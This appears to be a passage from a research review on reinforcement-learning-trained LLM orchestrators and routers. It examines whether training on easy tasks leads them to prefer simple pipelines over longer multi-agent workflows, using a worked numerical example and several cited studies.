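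xRouter lacks the experiment needed to show whether a simple pipeline is the better choice. That experiment would train the same 7B router under the same reward, but require it to consult a second model whenever the first reply failed a check, and then compare it with a router trained to make one well-chosen call. Moonshot compared Kimi K2.5 with and without sub-agents, but did not include a version trained equally hard to work alone.

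### Easy training tasks and hard problems

A policy can be optimal for its training tasks and still be wrong for harder ones. Suppose 2% of training questions are hard, and a complex strategy raises success on them from 20% to 60% but lowers it by one percentage point on the rest. Using the strategy on every question gains 0.8 points overall from the hard questions and loses 0.98 from the others, so always using the simple pipeline is better. The best policy would use the complex strategy only on hard questions, but it would gain just 0.8 points over the simple pipeline, so training offers little extra reward for learning it. On a test made up entirely of hard questions, the simple pipeline would score 20%, compared with 60% for the complex strategy.

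Harder search tasks do need longer workflows. *BrowseMaster* (2025) reports that fewer than ten searches are often not enough for them, and almost every WebDancer rollout contains fewer than ten. Turn limits used in training may also shorten workflows at test time. *REDSearcher* (2026) reports that its agent took fewer turns after reinforcement learning, especially on simpler benchmarks. It attributes this to the 20-turn limit during training, although the test allowed 30.

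The habit of taking more turns can also transfer to new tasks. In *SkyRL-Agent* (2025), training on software tasks raised the average number of turns from 18 to 25. The trained agent also made more searches than its base model on BrowseComp-Plus, a kind of task it had not trained on.

In the MASBENCH experiments, Ke and colleagues trained orchestrators on puzzles with two to four independent parts and tested them on harder ones with up to eight. As the puzzles grew, the orchestrators used more sub-agents and accuracy fell steadily, with no sudden drop beyond the training range. ToolOrchestra's released orchestrator adapted less well when Ke and colleagues gave it a new set of sub-agents. It often called none of them and scored 23.3% on AIME 2024, where a single sub-agent reached at least 50%. It had made about eight calls per task in its developers' own tests, so even a learned multi-step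 policy can become too simple in unfamiliar conditions.

None of these studies trains the same orchestrator separately on easy, mixed and hard tasks and then compares the results on hard ones. The most informative experiment of this kind would use hard tasks on which orchestrators forced to use a complex strategy have already done better than those using a simple one with the same budget. If only the orchestrator trained on easy tasks kept using a simple strategy, the choice of training tasks would be the cause.
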